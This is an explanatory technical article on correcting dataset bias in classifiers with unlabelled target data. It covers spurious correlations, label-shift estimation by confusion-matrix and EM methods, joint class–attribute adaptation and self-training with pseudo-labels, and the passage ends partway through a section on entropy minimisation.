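# Correcting dataset bias with unlabelled target data: self-training and invariant representations

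## Dataset bias and what unlabelled data can show about it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect a training set of inputs with labels (the classes that people have recorded for them), and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels. This works when the training set resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training set and those inputs. A classifier trained on biased data can score almost perfectly on fresh examples from the same source and still fail in practice, because it has learned a shortcut that works only on data from that source.

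Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use photographs of cows and camels to illustrate dataset bias. Most of the cows are on green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can minimise its training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. Such a network then fails on a cow standing on a beach. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

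The direct remedy for dataset bias is to label examples from the setting where the model will be used, but labelling can require experts, money or legal permission. Inputs from that setting without labels, called unlabelled target data, cost far less, and two families of methods try to use them to correct a biased model. In self-training, a model trains further on labels it predicted itself. Methods based on invariant representations remove information about a chosen property, such as the background, from the model's internal description of an input. Both depend on how much can be learned from unlabelled inputs.

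### Coloured digits

Suppose the task is to tell handwritten 2s from handwritten 4s, and each digit is either purple or green. The digit is the class, and colour is an attribute, meaning a property of the input other than the one to be predicted. The example simplifies one in *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), where every 2 in the training set is purple and every 4 is green or red. The table gives invented counts for two possible training sets and one set of target data.

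| Class–attribute combination | Skewed training set | Fully correlated training set | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2, purple | 5,700 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Digit 2, green | 300 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Digit 4, purple | 200 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Digit 4, green | 3,800 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Label skew is a difference between training and target data in how common each class is. In the skewed training set, 60% of the images are 2s, compared with 50% in the target data. Attribute skew is a difference in how attributes are distributed within each class. In the training set, 95% of the 2s are purple, compared with 50% in the target data. Either kind of skew can occur without the other. For example, the fully correlated training set has no label skew but the greatest possible attribute skew.

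Colour is a spurious feature here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training set but not in the target data. The rule "purple means 2, green means 4" is right for 95% of the skewed training set and 50% of the target data. It gets every green 2 and purple 4 wrong. These are the minority groups, whose combinations of class and attribute are rare in training. Because average accuracy can be high despite these errors, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for the colour rule.

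The support of a dataset is the set of combinations that occur in it, however rarely. The skewed training set has all four combinations in its support, while the fully correlated one has only two. Even one missing combination is enough to cause problems. Kehrenberg and colleagues' analysis implies that if only purple 4s were missing, a model could classify green digits by shape, answer "2" for anything purple, and never make a training error.

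### Three standard datasets

Most experiments in this field use one of three image datasets that researchers built or adapted to contain such a skew. Arjovsky and colleagues made Coloured MNIST from MNIST's greyscale handwritten digits, which they divided into two classes, "0 to 4" and "5 to 9". They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and then coloured each image red or green, so that colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both training and test images, so colour is the better predictor during training. A network trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, was 87.4% accurate on the training images and 17.1% accurate on the test images, well below chance. A network trained the same way on greyscale images was 73.0% accurate on the test images. There are other versions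 of Coloured MNIST, including the one by Kehrenberg and colleagues with purple 2s.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds. The class is waterbird or landbird, and 95% of each class appears on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in its usual set-up, where the class is blond or dark hair and the attribute is sex. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

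| Dataset | Average test accuracy, ordinary training (2019) | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |

The same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the smallest. A large network can memorise 56 exceptions and still use the background for all other images, so a few counterexamples in the training set do not stop a model from relying on colour or background.

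These datasets remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on all three and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. When it also changes the mix of bird species inside the Waterbirds minority group, the worst-group accuracy of most competing methods drops noticeably, so variation within a group defined by one class and one attribute can still affect accuracy.

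### Missing examples and wrong labels

*Learning with biased data* (Kehrenberg, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of dataset bias. With sampling bias, the training set systematically lacks examples that occur where the model will be used. With labelling bias, the recorded labels differ from the true ones in a way that correlates with a sensitive attribute such as sex. Kehrenberg treats a strong spurious correlation as a form of sampling bias. The coloured digits fit this description because every training label is correct but green 2s are absent or rare.

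Medicine has examples of both. Clinical trials often exclude pregnant women for safety reasons, so a model built on trial data has few or no examples of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a thin drain. A classifier can learn to spot the drain, but it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

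Under-diagnosis is the typical labelling bias. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on clean labels. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart in the images, the worse it did on the under-diagnosed group. When the groups looked alike, the other group's correct labels mostly made up for the wrong ones. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly flipped positive labels in a disadvantaged group, which strongly affected the share of that group's true positives that the model found. When 20% of those labels were flipped, leaving the group out of the training set gave a fairer model than including it. This is the opposite of the usual advice for sampling bias, which is to collect more examples of the group.

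Real datasets can have both faults at once. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models a dataset in which one group is under-represented and each of that group's positive examples has a fixed probability of being labelled negative. Selection can also determine which examples have labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, from an electrocardiogram. Only tested patients have a confirmed outcome, and the choice to test depends partly on clinical information that the model never receives.

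Most methods that use unlabelled target data address sampling bias. They take the training labels as correct and try to extend them to combinations that the training set lacks. Unlabelled inputs alone do little to address labelling bias. If annotators had labelled a third of the green 2s as 4s, the images would be the same, and no number of additional images would reveal the mistake.

### What the inputs leave open

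Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how probable each label is once the input is given. Unlabelled target data are a sample from the target p(x). They can show that the mix of inputs has changed since training. They can also show that purple images of a 4 exist when the training set had none. They never show p(y | x), the relation of input to label.

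In the fully correlated training set from the table, the labels show how to classify purple 2s and green 4s. The unlabelled target data show that green 2s and purple 4s also exist, but not how to label them. Each of these two kinds could take either label, so four rules fit the data.

| Rule | Green 2 | Purple 4 | Training errors | Share of target data labelled "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label by shape | "2" | "4" | 0 | 50% |
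| Label by colour | "4" | "2" | 0 | 50% |
| "2" only if 2-shaped and purple | "4" | "4" | 0 | 25% |
| "2" if 2-shaped or purple | "2" | "2" | 0 | 75% |

Every rule classifies the training set without error, and the target data have no labels that could show any of them to be wrong. Knowing that half of the target images are 2s eliminates the last two rules. The shape and colour rules remain, because each labels half of the target images "2". If 70% of the target images had been purple, with 2s making up half of each colour, the colour rule would have labelled 70% of the images "2", and the same knowledge would have left only the shape rule.

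Shape is the right answer because people want to read digits. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the term "diagonal dataset" for data in which several features vary together perfectly. They point out that a user may want a shape classifier today and a colour classifier later, and that choosing between them is part of how people specify the task. Networks often favour a different feature from the one the user wants. Mucsányi and colleagues report experiments in which networks favoured colour over size, size over shape, and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture.

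Extra data from the training source would not help either. Lee and colleagues consider the set of rules whose error on the training distribution is below some small ε. Any two rules in that set make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so a held-out sample from the same source cannot rank them. Unlabelled target data narrow the search by showing which inputs the rules disagree about. Choosing between the rules requires more information. In the cow and camel example, the label of a single cow in the desert would be enough.

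Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew p(x, y) in training and p(x) in the target setting exactly could determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift left exactly one possible p(y | x) for the target. In general, therefore, checking whether a correction has worked is as hard as finding the best correction.

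The difficulty does not depend on a perfect correlation. Garg and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves, which can be adapted to digits. Ignoring colour, suppose that 80% of 2s are clear, 80% of 4s are clear, and the rest of both are scrawls that look alike. The training set is half 2s, so half of its scrawls are 2s. The target data turn out to hold 72% clear 2s, 8% clear 4s and 20% scrawls. One explanation is label shift, in which 2s and 4s look as they always did but 90% of the digits are now 2s, so 90% of the scrawls are 2s as well. Another is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs has changed but the chance that a given input is a 2 has not, so half of the scrawls are still 2s. A model that labels every scrawl a "2" errs on 2% of the target data in the first case and on 10% in the second, even though the images are identical in both.

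*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) argues that whether p(x) carries information about labels depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the shape of p(x) can reflect the classes. If the input causes the label, p(x) should carry no information about how the label depends on the input, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) concludes that unlabelled data should then not help. In the 2012 experiments, adding unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets, where the label is a cause, and usually made little difference on the nine causal ones.

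It is debatable whether a digit's label causes its pixels or results from them. Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue, where one speaker holds that the writer's intention to draw a 2 caused the pixels and the other that an annotator chose the label in response to the pixels. The first view is more favourable to learning from unlabelled data, but even if it is right, such data would not solve the coloured example, because the images cluster by colour at least as readily as by shape.

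Any method that returns a single rule from such data has therefore added an assumption. Some methods assume that each class looks the same in the training and target data, so that the 2s, for example, differ only in how common they are. Self-training often relies on well-separated classes, with few inputs near the correct boundary between them. It also tends to need a starting model whose first predictions on the target data are mostly right. Methods that learn invariant representations may require a known or estimated balance, such as how common each class or class–attribute combination is in the target data.

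## Estimating a changed mix of labels and attributes from unlabelled data

The simplest correction leaves the trained model alone and changes only how common it takes each class to be. It rests on the label-shift assumption, that classes change in how common they are but not in how they look. With p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the target data, the assumption is

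q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every class y,

while q(y) may differ from p(y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which changes how many patients have pneumonia but not how pneumonia looks on an X-ray. The assumption allows label skew but not attribute skew. If 95% of 2s are purple in training and 50% are purple in the target data, then 2s no longer look the same.

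This assumption lets us calculate the share of 2s in the earlier example of the scrawled digits. Clear 2s make up 72% of the target data, and 80% of 2s are clear, so 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% of the target digits are 2s. Real images don't come sorted into clear 2s and scrawls, so practical estimators use a classifier's predictions to sort them.

### The confusion-matrix estimator

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the patients who have a disease (a true-positive rate of 0.8) and 10% of those who do not (a false-positive rate of 0.1). Its developers measured both rates on labelled examples that they had held out from training. At a new hospital the classifier flags 24% of patients. Under label shift the two rates still apply there, so the prevalence π, the share of patients with the disease, satisfies

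0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π).

The solution is π = 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%. Of the 24% of patients flagged, 16 percentage points are true cases and 8 are false alarms.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. The predicted class ŷ depends only on the input x, so if p(x | y) is unchanged, p(ŷ | y) is unchanged too. This gives one equation for each predicted class i:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j).

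The left side is the share of target inputs that the model assigns to class i. The numbers p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix, which shows how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Solving the equations gives the class proportions q(y). Lipton and colleagues call the method Black Box Shift Estimation because it needs nothing from the model except its predictions, and they note that epidemiologists used a version of it in 1966.

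The model can be inaccurate or biased, but its confusion matrix must be invertible so that the equations have exactly one solution. With two classes, the true-positive and false-positive rates must differ, preferably by a wide margin, because a small difference magnifies errors. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients changes the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.4, the same error would change it by 10 points. Sampling noise can also make an estimate negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. They also require every class in the target data to occur in the training data.

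### Correcting a single prediction

Once the new proportions are known, Bayes' theorem corrects each of the model's probabilities without retraining:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y).

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the disease classifier was trained on data with 50% prevalence and gives a patient a score of 0.6, while prevalence at the new hospital is 20%. The weight for "disease" is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the weight for "no disease" is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.24 / 0.88, or about 0.27. The most likely diagnosis changes from "disease" to "no disease", although the X-ray and the model are the same.

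Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the model, giving each training example the weight q(y) / p(y). In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) avoid retraining, partly because earlier work had found that such weights affect deep networks less than expected.

### The expectation-maximisation estimator

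The correction formula needs the new proportions, which can be estimated by averaging the corrected predictions. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) presents an algorithm that alternates between correcting the predictions and re-estimating the proportions. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the target labels, are missing.

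1. Start with the class proportions of the training set as the estimate of q(y).
2. Correct the model's probabilities for every target input with the formula above, using the current estimate of q(y).
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs, and make this average the new estimate of q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the disease example, if the classifier was trained at 50% prevalence, a flagged patient has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89% chance of having the disease under training conditions, and an unflagged patient has an 18% chance. When 24% of patients are flagged, the first average is 0.24 × 0.89 + 0.76 × 0.18, or about 35%. The next estimates are 28%, 24% and 22%, and they converge to 20%, the same answer the confusion matrix gave.

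Each round raises the likelihood, which is how probable the target inputs are under the estimated proportions. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. This removes the concern, raised earlier by Saerens and colleagues, that the algorithm might stop at a local maximum.

### What the two estimators need

EM treats the model's scores as probabilities, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 for a class should belong to that class. Neural networks are often overconfident. If the disease classifier gave scores of 99% and 1% instead of 89% and 18%, EM would converge to 23.5%, which is almost the raw share of flagged patients. Garg, Wu and colleagues (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, 2020) analysed a similar case with two overlapping bell curves and found that the error grows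 with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

| | Confusion-matrix estimator | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses from each target input | Predicted class, or class scores | Probability of every class |
| Use of held-out labelled data | Measuring error rates | Calibrating the scores |
| Calibrated scores | Not needed | Needed |
| Invertible confusion matrix | Needed | Needed |
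| Estimates | Can be negative | Always valid proportions |

EM is also subject to the invertibility condition. Garg and colleagues showed that, for a calibrated model, EM's condition for a unique answer is equivalent to the invertibility of a confusion matrix built from the model's probabilities. No algorithm can remove the underlying requirement, which *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states as linear independence of the classes' input distributions. For example, if images of a third class were distributed exactly like an even mixture of 2s and 4s, no quantity of unlabelled images could show how common that class was.

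EM uses more information than a confusion matrix of predicted classes, which doesn't distinguish a barely positive X-ray from an unmistakable one. Garg and colleagues attribute the confusion-matrix method's larger errors to this loss of detail. In their experiments, EM with good calibration had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

EM can also stay accurate under some changes that make the confusion-matrix estimator wrong. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) proves that, with two classes, EM finds the true proportions even if the classes change in appearance, as long as the ratio of their densities at each input stays the same. Suppose the share of scrawls rises from 20% to 40% among both 2s and 4s, and 90% of the target digits are 2s. EM still gives 90%. If the model labels every scrawl "2", the confusion-matrix estimator gives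 92.5%, because it is calculated with the old false-positive rate of 20% when the rate is now 40%.

### How well the estimates work

Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial dataset with classes of equal size, then applied them to test sets with different class proportions. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| True share of class 1 | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM |
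|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

Better estimates did not always improve the final predictions by much. At a true share of 10%, the confusion-matrix estimate was much worse than the EM estimate but still raised accuracy to 93.1%. Using the true proportions gave only 94.0%. On real diabetes data with a true share of 20%, EM estimated 24.8% and raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%.

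Calibration matters more for modern networks. Alexandari and colleagues changed the class proportions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Under their strongest shifts, with 8,000 examples, EM on uncalibrated scores had nearly nine times the squared error of a confusion-matrix estimator that also used scores. They then calibrated the network by dividing its raw outputs by a fitted constant and adding a fitted offset for each class. After calibration, EM had about a fifth of the other method's error. With 100 classes and mild shifts, however, a regularised confusion-matrix method was slightly better than EM at the largest sample size.

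They also tested a model that detects eye disease in diabetics. In the training data 73% of the images were of healthy eyes, and in one test 50% were. With 1,500 examples, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with it.

Later estimators mostly try to reduce this dependence on exact probabilities or to follow proportions that change over time. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) first counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the current count, and adds the resulting label to the count. This requires the top class to be right after correction, but not the exact probabilities. The method consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it assumes a fairly accurate model whose confident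 predictions are nearly all correct. Two Bayesian methods, *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), also assume that p(x | y) is fixed.

### Testing for label shift

A correction can do slight harm when nothing has changed, as the 50% row of the table shows. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new proportions fit the target inputs significantly better than the old ones. Lipton and colleagues test whether the mix of predicted classes has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives a sequential test, which accumulates evidence as data arrive and is valid however inaccurate the model is.

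These tests check whether the class proportions have changed, assuming label shift. Under this assumption p(x | y) is fixed, so a change in the distribution of inputs can only come from a change in the class proportions. Without it, a new scanner could trigger the test just as an outbreak would.

The label shift assumption is partly testable. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training examples by the estimated q(y) / p(y) and comparing the weighted inputs with the target inputs. Under label shift, the two should differ only by sampling and estimation error. A large difference is evidence against the assumption, but a small one does not prove it. In the scrawled-digit example, weights of 1.8 for 2s and 0.2 for 4s reproduce the mix of target images exactly, so the comparison would show no difference even if covariate shift were the true explanation.

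*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses target labels to test a correction chosen in advance. As each labelled outcome arrives, the test divides the probability the corrected model gave that outcome by the probability the original model gave it, then multiplies these ratios together. A large enough product supports the correction over the original model, and developers can check after every outcome without inflating the rate of false alarms. The test does not measure the size of the shift, so estimators based on unlabelled data are still needed.

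Other work weakens the assumption. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader condition that covers both label shift and covariate shift. The benchmark RLSbench tests methods on data where p(x | y) and the class proportions both change.

### Estimating labels and attributes together

Attribute skew can make these estimates badly wrong, because a change in the attribute can shift a model's predictions in the same way as a change in the labels. For example, a model that classifies digits by colour after training on the skewed set of coloured digits labels 95% of the training 2s and 5% of the training 4s as "2". If 70% of the target images are purple and 2s make up half of each colour, the confusion-matrix estimate of the share of 2s is (0.70 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 72%, although the true share is 50%.

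Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, solve this by treating each class–attribute combination as a class of its own. With a for the attribute, their assumption is

q(x | y, a) = p(x | y, a).

Each of the four combinations, such as green 2s, must look the same in both datasets but may become more or less common. This permits label skew and attribute skew at the same time. The method, test-time label-shift adaptation, works as follows.

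1. Train a model to predict the combination, p(y, a | x), instead of the class alone. This requires attribute labels in the training set but not in the target data.
2. Calibrate the model on held-out examples from the training source, and count how common each combination is in training, p(y, a).
3. Set the estimated target proportions π(y, a) equal to p(y, a).
4. For each target input, compute r(y, a | x) ∝ π(y, a) · p(y, a | x) / p(y, a), rescaled so that the four values add up to one.
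5. Replace π(y, a) with the average of r(y, a | x) over all target inputs, and repeat steps 4 and 5 until the estimates settle.
6. Add up the final values of r over the attribute to get the probability of each class.

Steps 3 to 5 apply the EM algorithm again, this time to a table of combinations. In step 1, a network trained on skewed data may learn little about shape, and later reweighting cannot correct this. Sun and colleagues therefore adjust the training objective so that the network learns as if all combinations were equally common. They multiply the real training frequencies back in before calibration.

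The corrected model still uses colour, but weights it according to how colour and digit are related in the target data. For example, a purple scrawl might have a shape that fits a 2 and a 4 equally well. In the skewed training set, purple 2s make up 57% of the images and purple 4s make up 2%, so the probability that the scrawl is a 2 is 57/59, or 97%. If all four combinations of digit and colour are equally common in the target data, the corrected probability is 50%. If 2s are usually green there, purple becomes evidence for a 4. An invariant model, whose predictions do not depend on colour, could not use this evidence.

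Sometimes the attribute is also an input recorded in both datasets, such as a patient's age. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) handles this case by assuming that the probability of the label given the attribute can change between datasets, but the distribution of the other features given both the label and the attribute stays the same.

### Results of the joint correction

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a version of Coloured MNIST in which they could vary the correlation between colour and class. They trained on one strong correlation and tested on 21 mixtures, ranging from one perfect correlation to its opposite. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Three patterns emerged:

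- The ordinary model steadily got worse as the correlation moved away from the one in training.
- Models trained to be insensitive to colour performed about equally well on every mixture.
- The adapted model matched the best of those insensitive models when colour and class were unrelated, and beat them at both extremes, where colour was informative again.

The adapted model estimated the proportions from unlabelled batches of 64 or 512 images. With the larger batches, it came closer to a version given the true proportions.

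The pattern was similar for chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. Sex was easier to predict from the images than the disease, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.86, so a model could easily use it as a shortcut. When the researchers left out calibration, there was a large gap between the adapted model and the version given the true proportions. Calibration therefore seems to matter mainly for estimating those proportions.

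Results were mixed on four standard datasets, including two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in CivilComments, it is to detect toxic comments.

| Dataset | Share of the largest combination, training → target | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
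| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, where the mix changed most, but made little difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the mix barely changed. On CivilComments, the most common combination of label and attribute became even more common, which favoured the ordinary model because it had specialised in that combination.

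Adaptation can also lower accuracy on rare groups. With models selected for worst-group accuracy, it reduced accuracy on CelebA's blond men from 84.7% to 51.3%, and on the worst MultiNLI group from 76.3% to 63.8%. The method is designed to maximise average accuracy on the target data, where blond men are also rare, so it resolves doubtful cases in favour of more common combinations. On Waterbirds, where the rare combinations became more common in the target data, worst-group accuracy rose from 88.4% to 93.7%. Someone who wants equal accuracy across groups could skip the estimation step and keep the model that treats all combinations as equally common, as Sun and colleagues did for their main worst-group results.

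Training can work with attribute labels for only a small share of the examples. Sun and colleagues hid the attribute for about 94% of the training examples and used a second model's predictions instead. Average accuracy on Waterbirds stayed at 95%, but worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell from 79% to 67%. Their validation sets still had every attribute label.

A harder problem is deciding which attributes to include. The assumption would fail if the mix of bird species changed within one class and background, because images in that combination would no longer look the same. Adding attributes makes the assumption more plausible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two classes and ten yes-or-no attributes give 2,048, many of which may have few or no training examples.

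### Rare and absent combinations

In the skewed training set, 2% of the images are purple 4s, compared with 25% in the target data. The correction multiplies the model's probability for "purple 4" by 25 / 2 = 12.5, which also magnifies any error in that probability. The rarer a combination is in training, the larger this factor becomes and the fewer examples the model has to learn it from.

The method fails altogether if a combination is absent from the training set. Green 2s have a training frequency of zero in the fully correlated set, so the algorithm starts with π(2, green) = 0. Step 4 multiplies by this zero, step 5 averages the results, and the estimate stays at zero. Starting from a positive guess does not help, because the ratio p(y, a | x) / p(y, a) is then zero divided by zero. That ratio represents what green 2s look like, and the model was trained on none. Alexandari and colleagues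 leave any class with zero training probability out of the estimate.

The algorithm still returns an answer after such an exclusion, but it can assign the target's green 2s and purple 4s only to the remaining combinations, purple 2s and green 4s. If the model relies on colour and half of the target images are purple, it correctly estimates that half are 2s but labels every green 2 as a 4. Missing combinations therefore need a method that can use unlabelled images to learn a new representation, not only to count the combinations the model was trained on.

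## How self-training with pseudo-labels works

A model needs labelled green 2s to learn what a green 2 looks like, and in self-training those labels come from a model's own predictions. A pseudo-label is a predicted label that developers treat as true. The model that produces the pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

1. Train a teacher on the labelled training set.
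2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled target inputs to get a probability for every class.
3. Keep the inputs on which the teacher is most confident, and take the most probable class as the pseudo-label.
4. Train a student on these inputs, usually together with the original labelled data.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

In the coloured-digit example, where the target data contain 2,500 images of each combination of colour and digit, a student can improve on its teacher. Suppose the teacher correctly labels every purple 2 and green 4, and 80% of the green 2s and purple 4s. Shape then agrees with 90% of the pseudo-labels and colour with 60%, so shape is now the better predictor for a student trained on all of them. If the teacher instead goes by colour alone, its pseudo-labels agree with colour every time and with shape half the time, which gives the student 10,000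 more examples of the colour rule.

### Design choices

Much of the evidence on how to set up this loop comes from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), who introduced *FixMatch*, a method for training image classifiers with very few labels. They varied one choice at a time on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled photographs.

**Hard or soft labels.** A hard label gives the teacher's most probable class 100%, while a soft label keeps the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a green 2 a 60% chance of being a 2, a soft label trains the student to output 60%, and a student that starts as a copy of the teacher gets no training signal from it. A hard label pushes the student towards certainty, which helps if the teacher is right and reinforces the error if it is wrong. Sharpening is a compromise that raises each probability to a power above one and rescales, so that squaring turns 60% into 69%.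 Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between sharpened and hard labels when they applied a confidence threshold.

Raising the confidence threshold leaves fewer pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are correct. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, and 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good. A low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number. With a biased teacher, though, confidence is a poor guide to whether a pseudo-label is correct, because a model that classifies by colour can label a purple 4 as a 2 with 99% confidence.

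**How often to refresh the labels.** Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, trained in long phases, using a larger share of the unlabelled data in each until they had used all of it. Sohn and colleagues computed new pseudo-labels for every batch. In segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image, the teacher is commonly a running average of the student's weights and changes slightly after every training step, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation*. Fixed labels preserve the teacher's mistakes for a whole phase, whereas with frequent refreshing any improvement or deterioration affects the labels immediately. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, found that refreshing at every step can reach better target accuracy in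 the same computing time, and they suggest more rounds with fewer passes over the data in each.

**Keeping the labelled loss.** Most methods minimise ℓ_s + λℓ_u, where ℓ_s is the error on the true labels, ℓ_u is the error on the pseudo-labels and λ sets their relative weight. The first term stops the student from drifting away from the task, but it doesn't discourage a shortcut that fits the training set perfectly, such as colour in the digit images where colour and label are fully correlated.

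### Agreement between altered copies

FixMatch also requires the model to give the same answer for two altered copies of one image. The weak alteration flips the image or shifts it by up to an eighth of its width. The strong one distorts it heavily and blanks out a patch. If the model gives the weakly altered copy of a photograph a 97% chance of being a ship, "ship" becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to answer "ship" for the strongly altered copy. If no class reaches 95%, the image contributes nothing in that step. Few images reach that threshold early in training and more do later, so the model starts with the easy cases without anyone scheduling them.

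With 250 labels, this reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to about 5%, compared with about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling. The two alterations had to differ in strength. When Sohn and colleagues used weak alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With strong alterations for both, training diverged early.

In these tests the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source, so the results are about scarce labels, not skewed ones. In one experiment that does bear on bias, Sohn and colleagues trained with a single labelled image per class and varied how typical that image was. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images and 10% with the most unusual ones. The unlabelled data were the same each time and could not make up for unrepresentative labelled images.

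The agreement requirement can weaken a shortcut only if the strong alteration changes the feature the shortcut uses. A model that distinguishes 2s from 4s by colour gives the same answer when a digit is shifted, bent or partly blanked out, so it meets the requirement without using shape. Randomly recolouring the digits would break the colour rule, but someone must first decide that colour should not matter.

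### Entropy minimisation

A closely related method has no explicit pseudo-labels. The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 prediction 0.33 and a 99/1 prediction 0.06. Entropy minimisation trains the model to lower the average entropy of its predictions on unlabelled inputs, or in other words to become more certain about them.

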